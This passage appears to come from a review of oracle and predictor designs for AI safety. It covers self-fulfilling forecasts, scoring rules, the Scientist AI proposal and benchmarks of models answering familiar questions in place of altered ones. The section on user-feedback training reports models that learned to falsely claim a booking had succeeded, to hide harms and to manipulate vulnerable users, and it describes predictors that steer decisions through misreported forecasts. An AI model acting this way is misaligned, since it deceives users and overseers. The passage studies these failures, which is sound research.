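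Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list that the operators consider safe, such as "yes" and "no", and people read every answer. A one-word answer is unlikely to persuade anyone to do anything, but it can still be self-fulfilling, as the bank example shows. The design therefore works best for questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Splitting a long answer between several such oracles is risky. If 5 bits is the longest safe message, two oracles that each send 5 bits could together choose among 1,024 answers, and the two halves could combine into a harmful message unless the operators can score each half separately.

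### An answer about another world

The obvious objection to the counterfactual oracle is that its readers don't live in the world it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only hidden answers. When they published a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the trained network's answer is 6, but the profit after publication is

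0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. The only self-consistent forecast for this company is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

How much an answer's effects matter depends on the question. An eclipse happens whether or not anyone reads the forecast, and a health ministry deciding whether to act on an epidemic may want to know what would happen if nobody reacted. An investor, however, needs a figure that will still hold after it is published. The gap between a forecast that ignores its own effects and one that includes them is largest for the oracles that people trust most.

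The design can also fail to predict what would happen if no one saw a forecast. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world where its own answer is hidden, but the other lab's answer is usually public in that world. In the profit example, suppose that investors react to whichever forecast they see. If one oracle predicts 6, the other's best answer is 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is then 8.88, and the answers keep rising until both oracles predict 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that either would have avoided on its own.

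A single lab can cause the same problem by rephrasing a question and asking again whenever an answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. If two labs each hid 1% of their answers independently, both answers to the same question would be hidden only once in 10,000 times. Labs could in principle hide their answers at the same random times, but every lab with an influential oracle would have to cooperate. Rubi and Johannes think the only complete solution is for oracles to predict a world in which oracles cannot exist, and they don't know how to train an oracle to do that. One commenter suggested that oracles instead predict a world where they exist but nobody can ever read their answers. That world is closer to the real one, but developers would still have no examples from it to train on.

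### Reporting a set of answers

If self-consistent forecasts are hard to avoid, one can accept them and stop the oracle from choosing between them. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that an oracle's influence is not the real problem, because people consult an oracle to act on what it says.

Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and a confident forecast will bring in more money and effort. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, meaning that if the oracle reports one of them, the probability of success matches it. The forecast of 0.8 is unstable, because repeatedly correcting a slightly lower one leads down to 0.1, while correcting a slightly higher one leads up to 0.9. Which forecast the oracle reports affects the startup's chance of success, and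 the founder's question doesn't specify which it should be. A capable system could learn to use that freedom for its own ends.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that people fix in advance. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle reports the set C. The founder might act on the whole set or on some narrower part of it, C′. A set qualifies if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result:

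C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Several sets may qualify, but one of them always lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports that one. To find it, one starts with the probability of success if the oracle says nothing. Then one adds the probabilities that would result from reporting any combination of the numbers found so far, and repeats this until nothing new appears. (Some cases need infinitely many steps, so Heitzig also gives a version that rounds the answer and always finishes.)

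In the worked example, the startup has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle gives no forecast. This is below the tipping point of 0.8, so the process leads down towards 0.1. The reported set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few isolated values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig also considers a variant that has to include every self-consistent forecast, and its reported set covers everything from 0.10 to 0.90.

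The rule moves the choice from the oracle to whoever picks the rule. The founder gets either a pessimistic answer that leaves out the futures in which she probably succeeds, or one so wide that it tells her almost nothing. Heitzig leaves open which is better. The oracle must also estimate how people would react to every possible report, although only the report it makes can be checked against what happens. The proposal is mathematical and has not yet been tested experimentally. Heitzig offers it partly as a tie-breaking rule for Scientist AI, a design for a predictor trained to estimate what is true.

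### Two predictors in competition

One can also ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. Hudson (2025) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this stops a forecast from changing the outcome through people's reactions, because the question already specifies the reaction. But asking this way lets the predictor influence which action people choose.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to give extra care to patients who have a 90% risk of death without it and a 20% risk with it. If the predictor reports both risks accurately, the hospital gives the care, and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.72 bits. If it instead reports a risk above 90% with the care, the hospital withholds the care. The predictor's accurate forecast of 90% without the care then has an expected loss of only 0.47 bits, and the false forecast is never checked against outcomes because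 no patient receives the care.

Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. A predictor gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, because the others' scores rise too, but it can still gain by being more accurate than they are. Hudson proves that, if all the predictors have the same information and their forecasts are combined by a suitable rule, the hospital picks the best action in every equilibrium and gets honest forecasts for that action. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve this without building in a preference for particular outcomes, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

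Hudson tested the method on small networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker tended to choose actions with better predicted results. During training, Hudson deliberately rewarded the networks for the effect of their forecasts on this choice. Without competition, the forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions, but accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving early. When the networks competed under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the quality of the decisions kept rising.

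In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the decision-maker. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same network reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. This suggests that developers could correct the behaviour after it appears. But Hudson created the incentive to steer on purpose, so the experiments don't show that an ordinary predictor would acquire it. The method also depends on describing the actions in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts can still influence which dish they order.

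### What past data leaves open

Training might never have created the incentive that all these designs try to remove. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained only on historical data, where its answers never affected the outcome. One possible oracle predicts the real world, including the effects of its answer. Another predicts the world as it would be without its answer. A third looks for the self-consistent forecast with the best expected score. All three could have the same training loss, and only their behaviour after deployment would distinguish them.

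Hiding answers at random during use produces more relevant training data, because the hidden answers come from the same stream of questions as the answers people read. But this doesn't establish why the system gives its answers. A person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight answers about a fictional world, but may choose the answer to impress friends in the real one. Similarly, an oracle could predict what would happen if its answer were hidden, but choose that prediction for its effects in the real world.

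Rubi and Johannes nevertheless give a reason for optimism. Any good oracle must estimate probabilities. An oracle that maximised its score would also have to work out how each possible report would change those probabilities, but on historical data this extra work does not improve the score. Training may therefore favour the simpler policy of reporting the estimates. This seems plausible, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

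Base models are in much the same position because, as janus argued, predicting documents that already exist gives them no reward for steering people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls training "consequence-invariant" if the effects of deployed answers never feed back into it. Ordinary pretraining on a fixed collection of documents comes close to this.

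Hudson lists some ways a predictor could still come to exploit its influence. A network might learn to search for the prediction with the best expected score, or it might generalise badly from historical data to situations where its answers matter. Selection between finished models could have the same effect. Suppose a company tries ten forecasting models in public for a year and keeps the most accurate. It may end up with a model whose forecasts influenced events, even though no step in that model's training rewarded this.

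### Reward that arrives after the user has acted

Post-training can reward a model much more directly for the effects of its answers. A rater who scores an answer immediately may reward flattery, but can't reward what the reader does afterwards. If users give the reward later in a conversation, it can depend on what they did because of the answer.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) created this situation with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Other language models simulated the users and rated the model's replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings. In one setting, users read the model's advice before deciding whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking for the first time. Users who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation, which could raise their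 later ratings. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and its users went ahead far more often than before.

In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. Only the second reply is an attempt to change what the user does, but both are ways to get a good rating without booking the ticket.

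The researchers also tested a setting in which users asked for something like therapy and only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them this encouragement, while behaving normally with everyone else. This behaviour would barely show up in a test that averaged over all users. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations before training helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

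This is good evidence that a language model can learn to choose answers for their effects, and with little training, since the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It is weak evidence of how often real users would teach a model to do so, because the researchers built in the link between harmful choices and higher ratings, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes the artificial setup less reassuring, because only a small minority of users would need to give such feedback.

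### Published answers that return as training text

Self-fulfilling answers can also arise without any reward for influence, if developers retrain a predictor on data that its own answers have affected. Hardt analyses a simple version in which the average outcome is

α × s + β × p

where s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the predictor, p is the published prediction, and α and β measure how strongly each one counts. Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional companies fit this formula, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.6. Suppose that the predictor starts with a forecast of 6 and that its developers retrain it after each publication. Its forecasts will be 7.8, then 8.88, then 9.53, and will eventually settle at 10.5. In each round the predictor merely fits the latest data, but the forecast still becomes self-fulfilling.

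Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than maximising the score, because the oracle doesn't choose between self-consistent forecasts for any purpose. The forecast it reaches depends on where the process started. In their bank example, repeated retraining from a forecast of 50% would end at 10%, while starting from 70% would end at 90%. The run in the second case would be unintended, but it would harm the bank's customers as much as a deliberate one.

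With language models, the part that doesn't depend on the predictor is the text people write on their own. Suppose that 10% of each new training collection is fresh human text, that the rest comes from the previous model, and that each new model fits its collection perfectly. The difference between the model's frequencies and those of human text then shrinks by 10% per round, so 35% of it remains after ten rounds and 4% after thirty. Hardt's analysis of such mixtures agrees with earlier findings that adding real data can keep retraining stable. But the process only brings the model back to what people write. In the earlier example of careful and casual writers, the model would return to giving the right answer 56.5% of the time.

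Even this requires the human text to be independent of the model. If half of the fresh text repeats what people read in the model's answers, only 5% of the collection corrects the model, and 60% of the original difference remains after ten rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes a different loop, in which a model's outputs change what users like, and users' preferences then determine which outputs developers keep for retraining. Some systems generate and select their own training examples, so they need no published text. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats these "self-evolving" language models as another case of performative prediction.

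Developers may be able to measure how strong such a loop is. In Hardt's model, two rounds of retraining are enough. The company forecast rose by 1.8 in the first round and 1.08 in the second, so β = 1.08/1.8 = 0.6. Developers could then subtract the predictor's influence from the data. The calculation works only if the independent part of the outcome stays the same between rounds. That assumption is doubtful for human writing, because opinions and facts change for reasons unrelated to the model.

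## The view that a predictor must be trained on truth rather than on text

A counterfactual oracle learns from measured outcomes, so its training doesn't reward it for repeating popular mistakes, but people can only ask it questions whose answers an automatic system can score. A base model learns from text on every subject and picks up the mistakes in that text. The Scientist AI programme tries to combine the two in a model that learns from everything people have written but predicts what is true.

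Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The fullest account is the 2026 paper in which Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariant training.

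### Two kinds of record

The core of the system is a predictor that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor returns 0.05. A language model instead computes the probabilities of the words in that sentence.

The raw training data would be the same as for a language model, but software would first rewrite it in a step called contextualization. Each record would then take one of two forms, which differ in syntax. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records what a named source said, where and when. For example, the claim that the Sun goes round the Earth is false, but a record that Ptolemy made the claim is true. Anything doubtful becomes a communication act, as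 does a remark like "Hello!", which is neither true nor false.

Some developers also identify the source of ordinary training text by attaching its web address, but their models still have to predict the words that follow. Scientist AI has to explain why the source said what it did. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, the possible explanations must include "x is true", written in the same syntax as the factual observations. Whether x is true is a latent variable, meaning the data do not show it directly. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes other explanations, such as the speaker's motives. The predictor gives each explanation a probability and can average its answer over several sets of explanations.

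A user can then ask about x itself instead of what somebody would say about it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) suggests that the public should be able to ask questions only in this "fact mode".

### A forum post about lightning

Suppose a forum user writes that lightning never strikes the same place twice. This is a myth, since lightning often hits tall buildings several times a year.

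A language model in training receives the words "Lightning never strikes the same place" and has to predict the next one. If 95% of documents with those words continue with "twice", the model does best by giving "twice" a probability of 95%, whether or not the sentence is true. Each additional copy of the myth in the training data raises that probability.

Scientist AI records that this user wrote the sentence on this forum on a certain date, and treats the sentence itself as a latent variable, T. In an invented example, T has a probability of 50% before any evidence. Someone who brings up the subject would write the sentence 90% of the time if it were true and, because it is a familiar saying, 60% of the time if it were false. After one post, the odds in favour of T are 1.5 to one, a probability of 60%.

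The ten posts are better explained by all ten users repeating the same proverb, in which case the later posts add almost nothing and the probability of T stays near 60%. If each post were independent evidence, the probability would rise to 98%. Suppose an engineer then reports that lightning hit one tower eight times in a year, and that such a report is 200 times as likely if T is false. The probability of T falls from 60% to 0.7%, but a model that had counted the posts as independent would still put it at 22%. The two-part format therefore doesn't guarantee a good answer, because the model also needs a good account of why people write what they do.

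If it has one, it can give a 95% probability that a forum user would finish the sentence with "twice" and a probability below 1% that the finished sentence is true. Bengio and colleagues argue, but have not tested, that the new format loses none of the information needed to predict text, because one can turn "the next word is 'twice'" into a statement and ask for its probability.

### What the predictor should converge to

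The target of the training is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is the contextualized dataset and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data. The prior covers all the causal models that the system can express, meaning programs that describe how some events and facts produce others, and it favours short ones. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers match this posterior. An honest predictor can therefore be wrong, for instance because the data are too thin.

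More computation should bring the predictor closer to Pₙ, and more data should bring Pₙ closer to the best estimate that observation allows. This requires that at least one of the causal models is correct, that the growing dataset eventually reveals what observation can reveal about that model, and that nobody has selected the data to mislead. The posterior must also be the only minimum of the training objective.

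Even then, training might not reach the minimum. Bengio and colleagues assume that it gets arbitrarily close on nearly all the questions users ask, and prove from this that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For example, as training continues, the predictor gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90% on a share of questions that shrinks to zero. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption, because each such question needs a gap of more than five percentage points, and gaps of that size are already assumed to disappear. The result also gives no figure for how much data or computation a particular level of accuracy would take.

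### What "disinterested" means

A disinterested predictor does not favor any of the outcomes its answers could bring about. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, in which a predictor gains nothing from the effects of its answers. It can still forecast those effects when asked. If several answers would be self-consistent, software outside the network chooses between them using explicit criteria that people have audited. Heitzig would replace that choice with a mathematical rule.

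The formal definition requires training to be symmetrical, so that swapping two futures makes no difference to it if they follow from the same past and are equally probable beforehand. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and a published forecast of the chance of "up" comes true if it lies between 25% and 75%. A predictor with a goal could move the number towards 10 by forecasting a high chance of "up" below 10 and a low chance above it. A fully symmetrical predictor would have to push the number just as strongly towards −10. But it could still keep the number near 0, which is its own mirror image, so symmetry doesn't exclude every goal.

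The paper's main theorem is about danger rather than honesty. It assumes a guardrail, which asks the predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of some harm that the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, deploying it raises the odds of that harm by more than a set amount. Now sort all possible predictors into groups with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when networks start from random settings, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then, at every stage,

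probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But one misconception about what harms people could cause all 10,000 errors, and then the share could be close to 1%. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. Neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice, and they accept that experiments could refute a low estimate of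 R but not confirm one.

### Who decides what is a fact

Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but do not give a method. Their examples leave the boundary between facts and claims unclear, so somebody has to decide when a theory has become a fact. They would record a published scientific theory as a communication act, so that the model does not have to treat the current consensus as true. Yet they use "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero lists the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer as factual.

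Measurements raise the same problem. LawZero also counts the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as a fact, but a dataset would normally contain that number because some weather service published it. In the river case, a low mercury reading from a bribed laboratory looks like any other reading. If the software records it as a fact, the result could be worse than ordinary training, because the mathematics treats every observed statement as true, which rules out bribery. If the software records it as a claim, the model can allow for bribery. But by that standard nearly all published measurements are claims, and few facts remain apart from proofs and the outputs of programs.

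The proposed response is to treat doubtful records as claims, check the data for suspicious entries, and have the system withhold more answers where a labelling error could do harm. This is sensible, but it may leave only a small supply of facts.

A first prototype might use a looser standard. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested using existing language models to label who said what and to list facts that 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. Such a list would be easy to make, but its labels would mark what nearly everyone accepts, which may not be true.

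### Learning the labeller instead of the truth

A model could learn to predict which statements the software labels as facts without learning which statements are true. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 temperatures in the factual records come from a sensor that reads two degrees too high. A model that treats the factual syntax as reporting the real temperature will predict those 20 records badly, whereas one that treats it as reporting what the software records can learn the sensor's error and predict all 1,000 well. Training would favour the second interpretation, which is the wrong one. If the labels contain no errors, both interpretations fit them equally well, and their predictions differ only on questions that nobody has labelled, which are the ones people would want to ask.

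This is a form of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report information it represents internally when people can't check the answer. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it. Their main reply is that the words of a factual statement also appear in claims, measurements and proofs. An interpretation has to fit all of these, as well as paraphrases, translations and contradictions. A strange private meaning would fit them badly or need a longer description. They also argue that facts are efficient explanations. If a compound has a certain property, this one fact explains what chemists in many countries have written about it.

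The reply works well against arbitrary misreadings but less well against the interpretation "what well-informed people accept", which also stays the same across paraphrases and languages. That interpretation may explain text more directly than truth does, since facts mostly influence what people write through what they believe. For example, in 1975 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid rather than bacteria. A model trained on that year's medical writing could explain it well under either interpretation, truth or accepted opinion.

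Bengio and colleagues agree that these are assumptions to test. They suggest asking about the same claim in both syntaxes, rewording and translating questions, and looking for contradictions. A model of expert opinion could pass most of these tests, so a better test would give the predictor measurements that contradict the experts and check whether its factual answers agree with the measurements.

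In the interview, Bengio gives another reason for optimism. Researchers who study the problem usually assume that a model's hidden variables have no names, so nobody knows where to look for its beliefs. In Scientist AI, the hidden variables are sentences, so a user can ask about them. Bengio accepts that the network could also hold beliefs that no sentence expresses, which people would have to find by examining its internal activity. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he makes the more limited claim that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. Even this claim holds only if the model has learned that the factual syntax means truth.

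### Claims that nobody can check

On many questions in history, psychology and politics, the data contain only communication acts. The rule that "x is true" must be among the explanations is meant to give the model practice at judging claims even on these questions, but practice cannot supply missing evidence. Suppose that many travellers praised the wine at an inn that closed long ago, either because the wine was good or because the landlord paid them. If both explanations were equally probable beforehand and predict the praise equally well, the probability that the wine was good stays at 50% however many reports there are. Only a different sort of evidence, such as the landlord's accounts, could change it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that Scientist AI would leave such a question open and average over both explanations, without seeking an experiment to settle it.

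The guarantee for such questions is limited. Nobody can observe another person's intentions, but once the data and the prior are fixed, whether the posterior probability of some intention is below 30% is a mathematical question. With enough computation, the predictor should answer it correctly. The probability may still be a poor guide to what the person intends, because it depends heavily on the prior when evidence is scarce.

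Moral claims are harder still. The system can record that someone called torture wrong whether or not moral claims can be true. Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that it would find moral truths, if any exist.

### How far the work has got

The paper contains no experiments. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, and in November Be Giant said researchers were still building the system. Bengio said in the interview that the guarantees require training a network from scratch. The researchers plan to do this with small models of under 10 billion parameters, and separately to fine-tune larger existing models without the guarantees. In both cases they want to show that honesty improves without reducing ability.

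Until then, the closest evidence comes from ordinary language models, and it is mixed. Sutradhar and Roger used a "facts" tag to show that fine-tuning can make a model treat tagged statements much like background knowledge. But Slocum and colleagues found that the source given for a false claim made little difference to how far Llama adopted it. Naming the source is therefore probably not enough while a model is still learning to predict text. Most of the benefit would have to come from the new training objective, which has the least evidence behind it.

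### Compared with rewarding truthful answers

Ordinary training for truthfulness also depends on people's judgements, but of the model's answers rather than its data. Suppose that 60% of raters believe the lightning myth. A base model trained only on their writing would repeat the myth about 60% of the time. A model trained purely to win their approval would repeat it every time, because most of them would approve. Scientist AI would treat each rating as another communication act, which is good evidence about the raters but weak evidence about lightning.

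When a program can check the answer, the two approaches have much the same information, because a reward for a correct sum and a factual record of that sum both come from running the calculation. They differ more when no program can check the answer. Reward then pushes a model towards answers that raters like, while Scientist AI has to extend what it learned from the labelled facts. If Scientist AI has learned to predict the labeller instead of the truth, it will give the answers that the labelling process would have accepted.

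That would still be a failure, but probably a less dangerous one. Raters read an answer before they score it, so a model can earn reward by flattering or misleading them. The labels in a fixed dataset exist before the predictor answers anything, so its answers can't influence them. This advantage doesn't depend on the theorem or on the assumption that training converges.

It also makes mistakes slower to correct. If a deployed forecast turns out wrong, developers cannot penalise the predictor for it. They can only add the outcome as one more record in the dataset for a later training run.

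## Does the model answer the question posed or a more familiar one?

Experiments can test some of the five views' disagreements, starting with whether a model answers the question it receives. It can fail by continuing the text without answering, answering a better-known question that resembles the one asked, or going along with a false assumption in the question.

### Bare questions put to base models

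Base models continue a question like any other text, so they may not answer it. After "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" a base model might write the rest of a forum post, adding that salt has already failed. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that base models given a bare query may repeat it, add more questions, add context, or answer it badly. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) attributes the extra questions to lists of questions in the training data.

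In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often six base models answer questions. They gave each model 500 maths questions with no surrounding text, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response attempted an answer, regardless of quality. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. Both DeepSeek-V3-Base and the Llama model answered more often when the researchers presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

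Qwen2.5-Math's developers put question-and-answer pairs from chat models into its pretraining text, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers joined each question directly to its answer. In such text, the most likely continuation of a bare question is an answer, so the Qwen result doesn't show that prediction alone leads to answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five maths tests fell from 38.2% to almost zero with the conversation format that helped DeepSeek-V3-Base. A model that developers call a base model may therefore have had a lot of training in answering questions, in one particular format.

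Post-training gives every chat model practice at answering requests. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes the standard method of training on example answers, in which the loss covers only the response, not the request. A chat model therefore rarely continues a question as a base model would, unless someone removes the chat format, as Marks and colleagues did with their request for a cat poem.

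Few-shot prompts also get base models to answer questions, which allows a fairer comparison with chat models. *ListQA* (2026) compares three base models with their post-trained versions on questions that call for a list of facts. The base models received solved examples because, without them, a bad answer could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it hadn't recognized the expected format. Post-training improved the format only slightly but made the lists much more accurate. So even when a base model is clearly answering the question, its answers can be worse than those of its post-trained version.

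### Riddles with the trick removed

A chat model that always answers can still answer the wrong question, as in the earlier example of the feathers and the steel. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* with 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a horse is tied to a 5-metre rope and its food is 15 metres away. The horse can reach the food because the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. The researchers then changed a few words to remove the trick. In the altered version, the rope ties the horse to a post and the food is 3 metres away, within reach. A model that replies that the rope isn't attached to anything has answered the original riddle and contradicted the one it was given.

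Nine chat models answered each original and altered riddle ten times, without extended reasoning. They were right 84.9% of the time on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, and 90.8% of their mistakes on the altered versions involved looking for a trick. The 100 people who took the same test did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%).

The comparison with people can't show whether those who know a riddle would make the same mistake as the models, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew it. The models knew many of the riddles. Given the first 40% of a riddle's words, the two models with the best recall completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Comparing the models' answers with how well they could recite each riddle provides better evidence. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds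 of a right answer by 1.43 on the original riddle but by 0.76 on the altered version.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles. One of the original puzzles concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, because two of the counts would have to be zero, and the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by 3. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two counts by one and raises the third by two, which shifts all three remainders by the same amount, so they stay different.

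The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off to leave a single colour. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it applied the remainder argument from the original puzzle and never said which meetings would achieve it. Counting only correct answers would not show that o1 had reused the familiar argument.

Malek and colleagues also moved 64 of the trivial puzzles to new settings to separate the effect of the wording from that of the logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models did better in the new settings, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and OpenAI's o3 from 75% to 80%. So some of the mistakes came from the puzzles' resemblance to the famous ones.

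School problems show the same effect. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected 158 pairs of simple text problems in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. On average, models scored 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals.

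The table gives the percentage of right answers in these three tests.

| Test | Who answered | Reasoning first | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malek and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| | o3 | Yes | 87.6 | 74.2 |
| Yan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 77.3 | 26.8 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 80.0 | 25.1 |
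| | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 86.5 | 22.7 |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| | GPT-5.4 | No | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| | 100 people | – | 50.5 | 80.5 |

The gap between scores on original and altered problems depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same on both sets of original problems, but 59.8% on one altered set and 22.7% on the other. The gap also depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 63.

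### The car wash

Everyday questions can also resemble more familiar ones. In February 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Four chat assistants recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly seven open models favoured "walk" over "drive" as the distance grew from 10 metres to 100 km. They did this for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense.

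Distance shouldn't affect the answer for the car wash, because the car has to be there. But the two curves had much the same shape, with the car-wash curve shifted towards driving. Six of the models switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 km. In effect, they answered the ordinary question about short trips, with too small a correction for the car. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

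So a right answer is weak evidence unless the model also changes its answer when the obstacle disappears. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions. In one pair, the questions differ only in whether the object is a couch or a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 allowed for the obstacle in essentially every trial that had one, but it also answered as if there were an obstacle in 18% of the trials without one. GPT-5.4 made that mistake in 31% of those trials, and human raters in about 10%. With their default reasoning settings, the models did much better than the riddles would suggest.

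### Whether reasoning first closes the gap

In the tests by Malek and colleagues, models that reason before answering generally did better on the trivial puzzles, though they also differ from the other models in other ways. Yan and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and its score on altered problems was almost the same. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Structured prompts that guided the models' reasoning improved their scores on the variants, but not to the near-perfect level they reached on the originals.

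Later results are more favourable. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on logic problems in two equivalent wordings. With medium or high reasoning effort, the model was nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 steps. At 2,048 steps with high effort, it scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the other. These problems have no famous answer that the model could give instead, so the result concerns sensitivity to wording in general.

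Reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer. Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle asks how a population grows from one pair. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the pair is permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model without reasoning got this right. A reasoning model considered the literal reading but rejected it as trivial, assumed the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and gave the Fibonacci answer. More careful reading wouldn't have fixed this error, because the model had already taken the altered condition into account.

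### Questions that assume something false

The altered car problem assumes that the cars will meet, but they never do. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tests how much such assumptions matter by asking about false claims in five ways, from neutral to strongly presupposing that the claim is true. Without reasoning, the open model GPT-OSS 20B was accurate on 72.7% of the neutral questions and 15.5% of those with the strongest presupposition. Medium reasoning raised these figures to 78.8% and 29.6%. Reasoning helped Qwen 3 8B most where the presupposition was strongest, adding 19 points there and 5 on neutral questions. Even with reasoning, however, its accuracy fell from 80.0% on neutral questions to 55.2% on those with the strongest presupposition.

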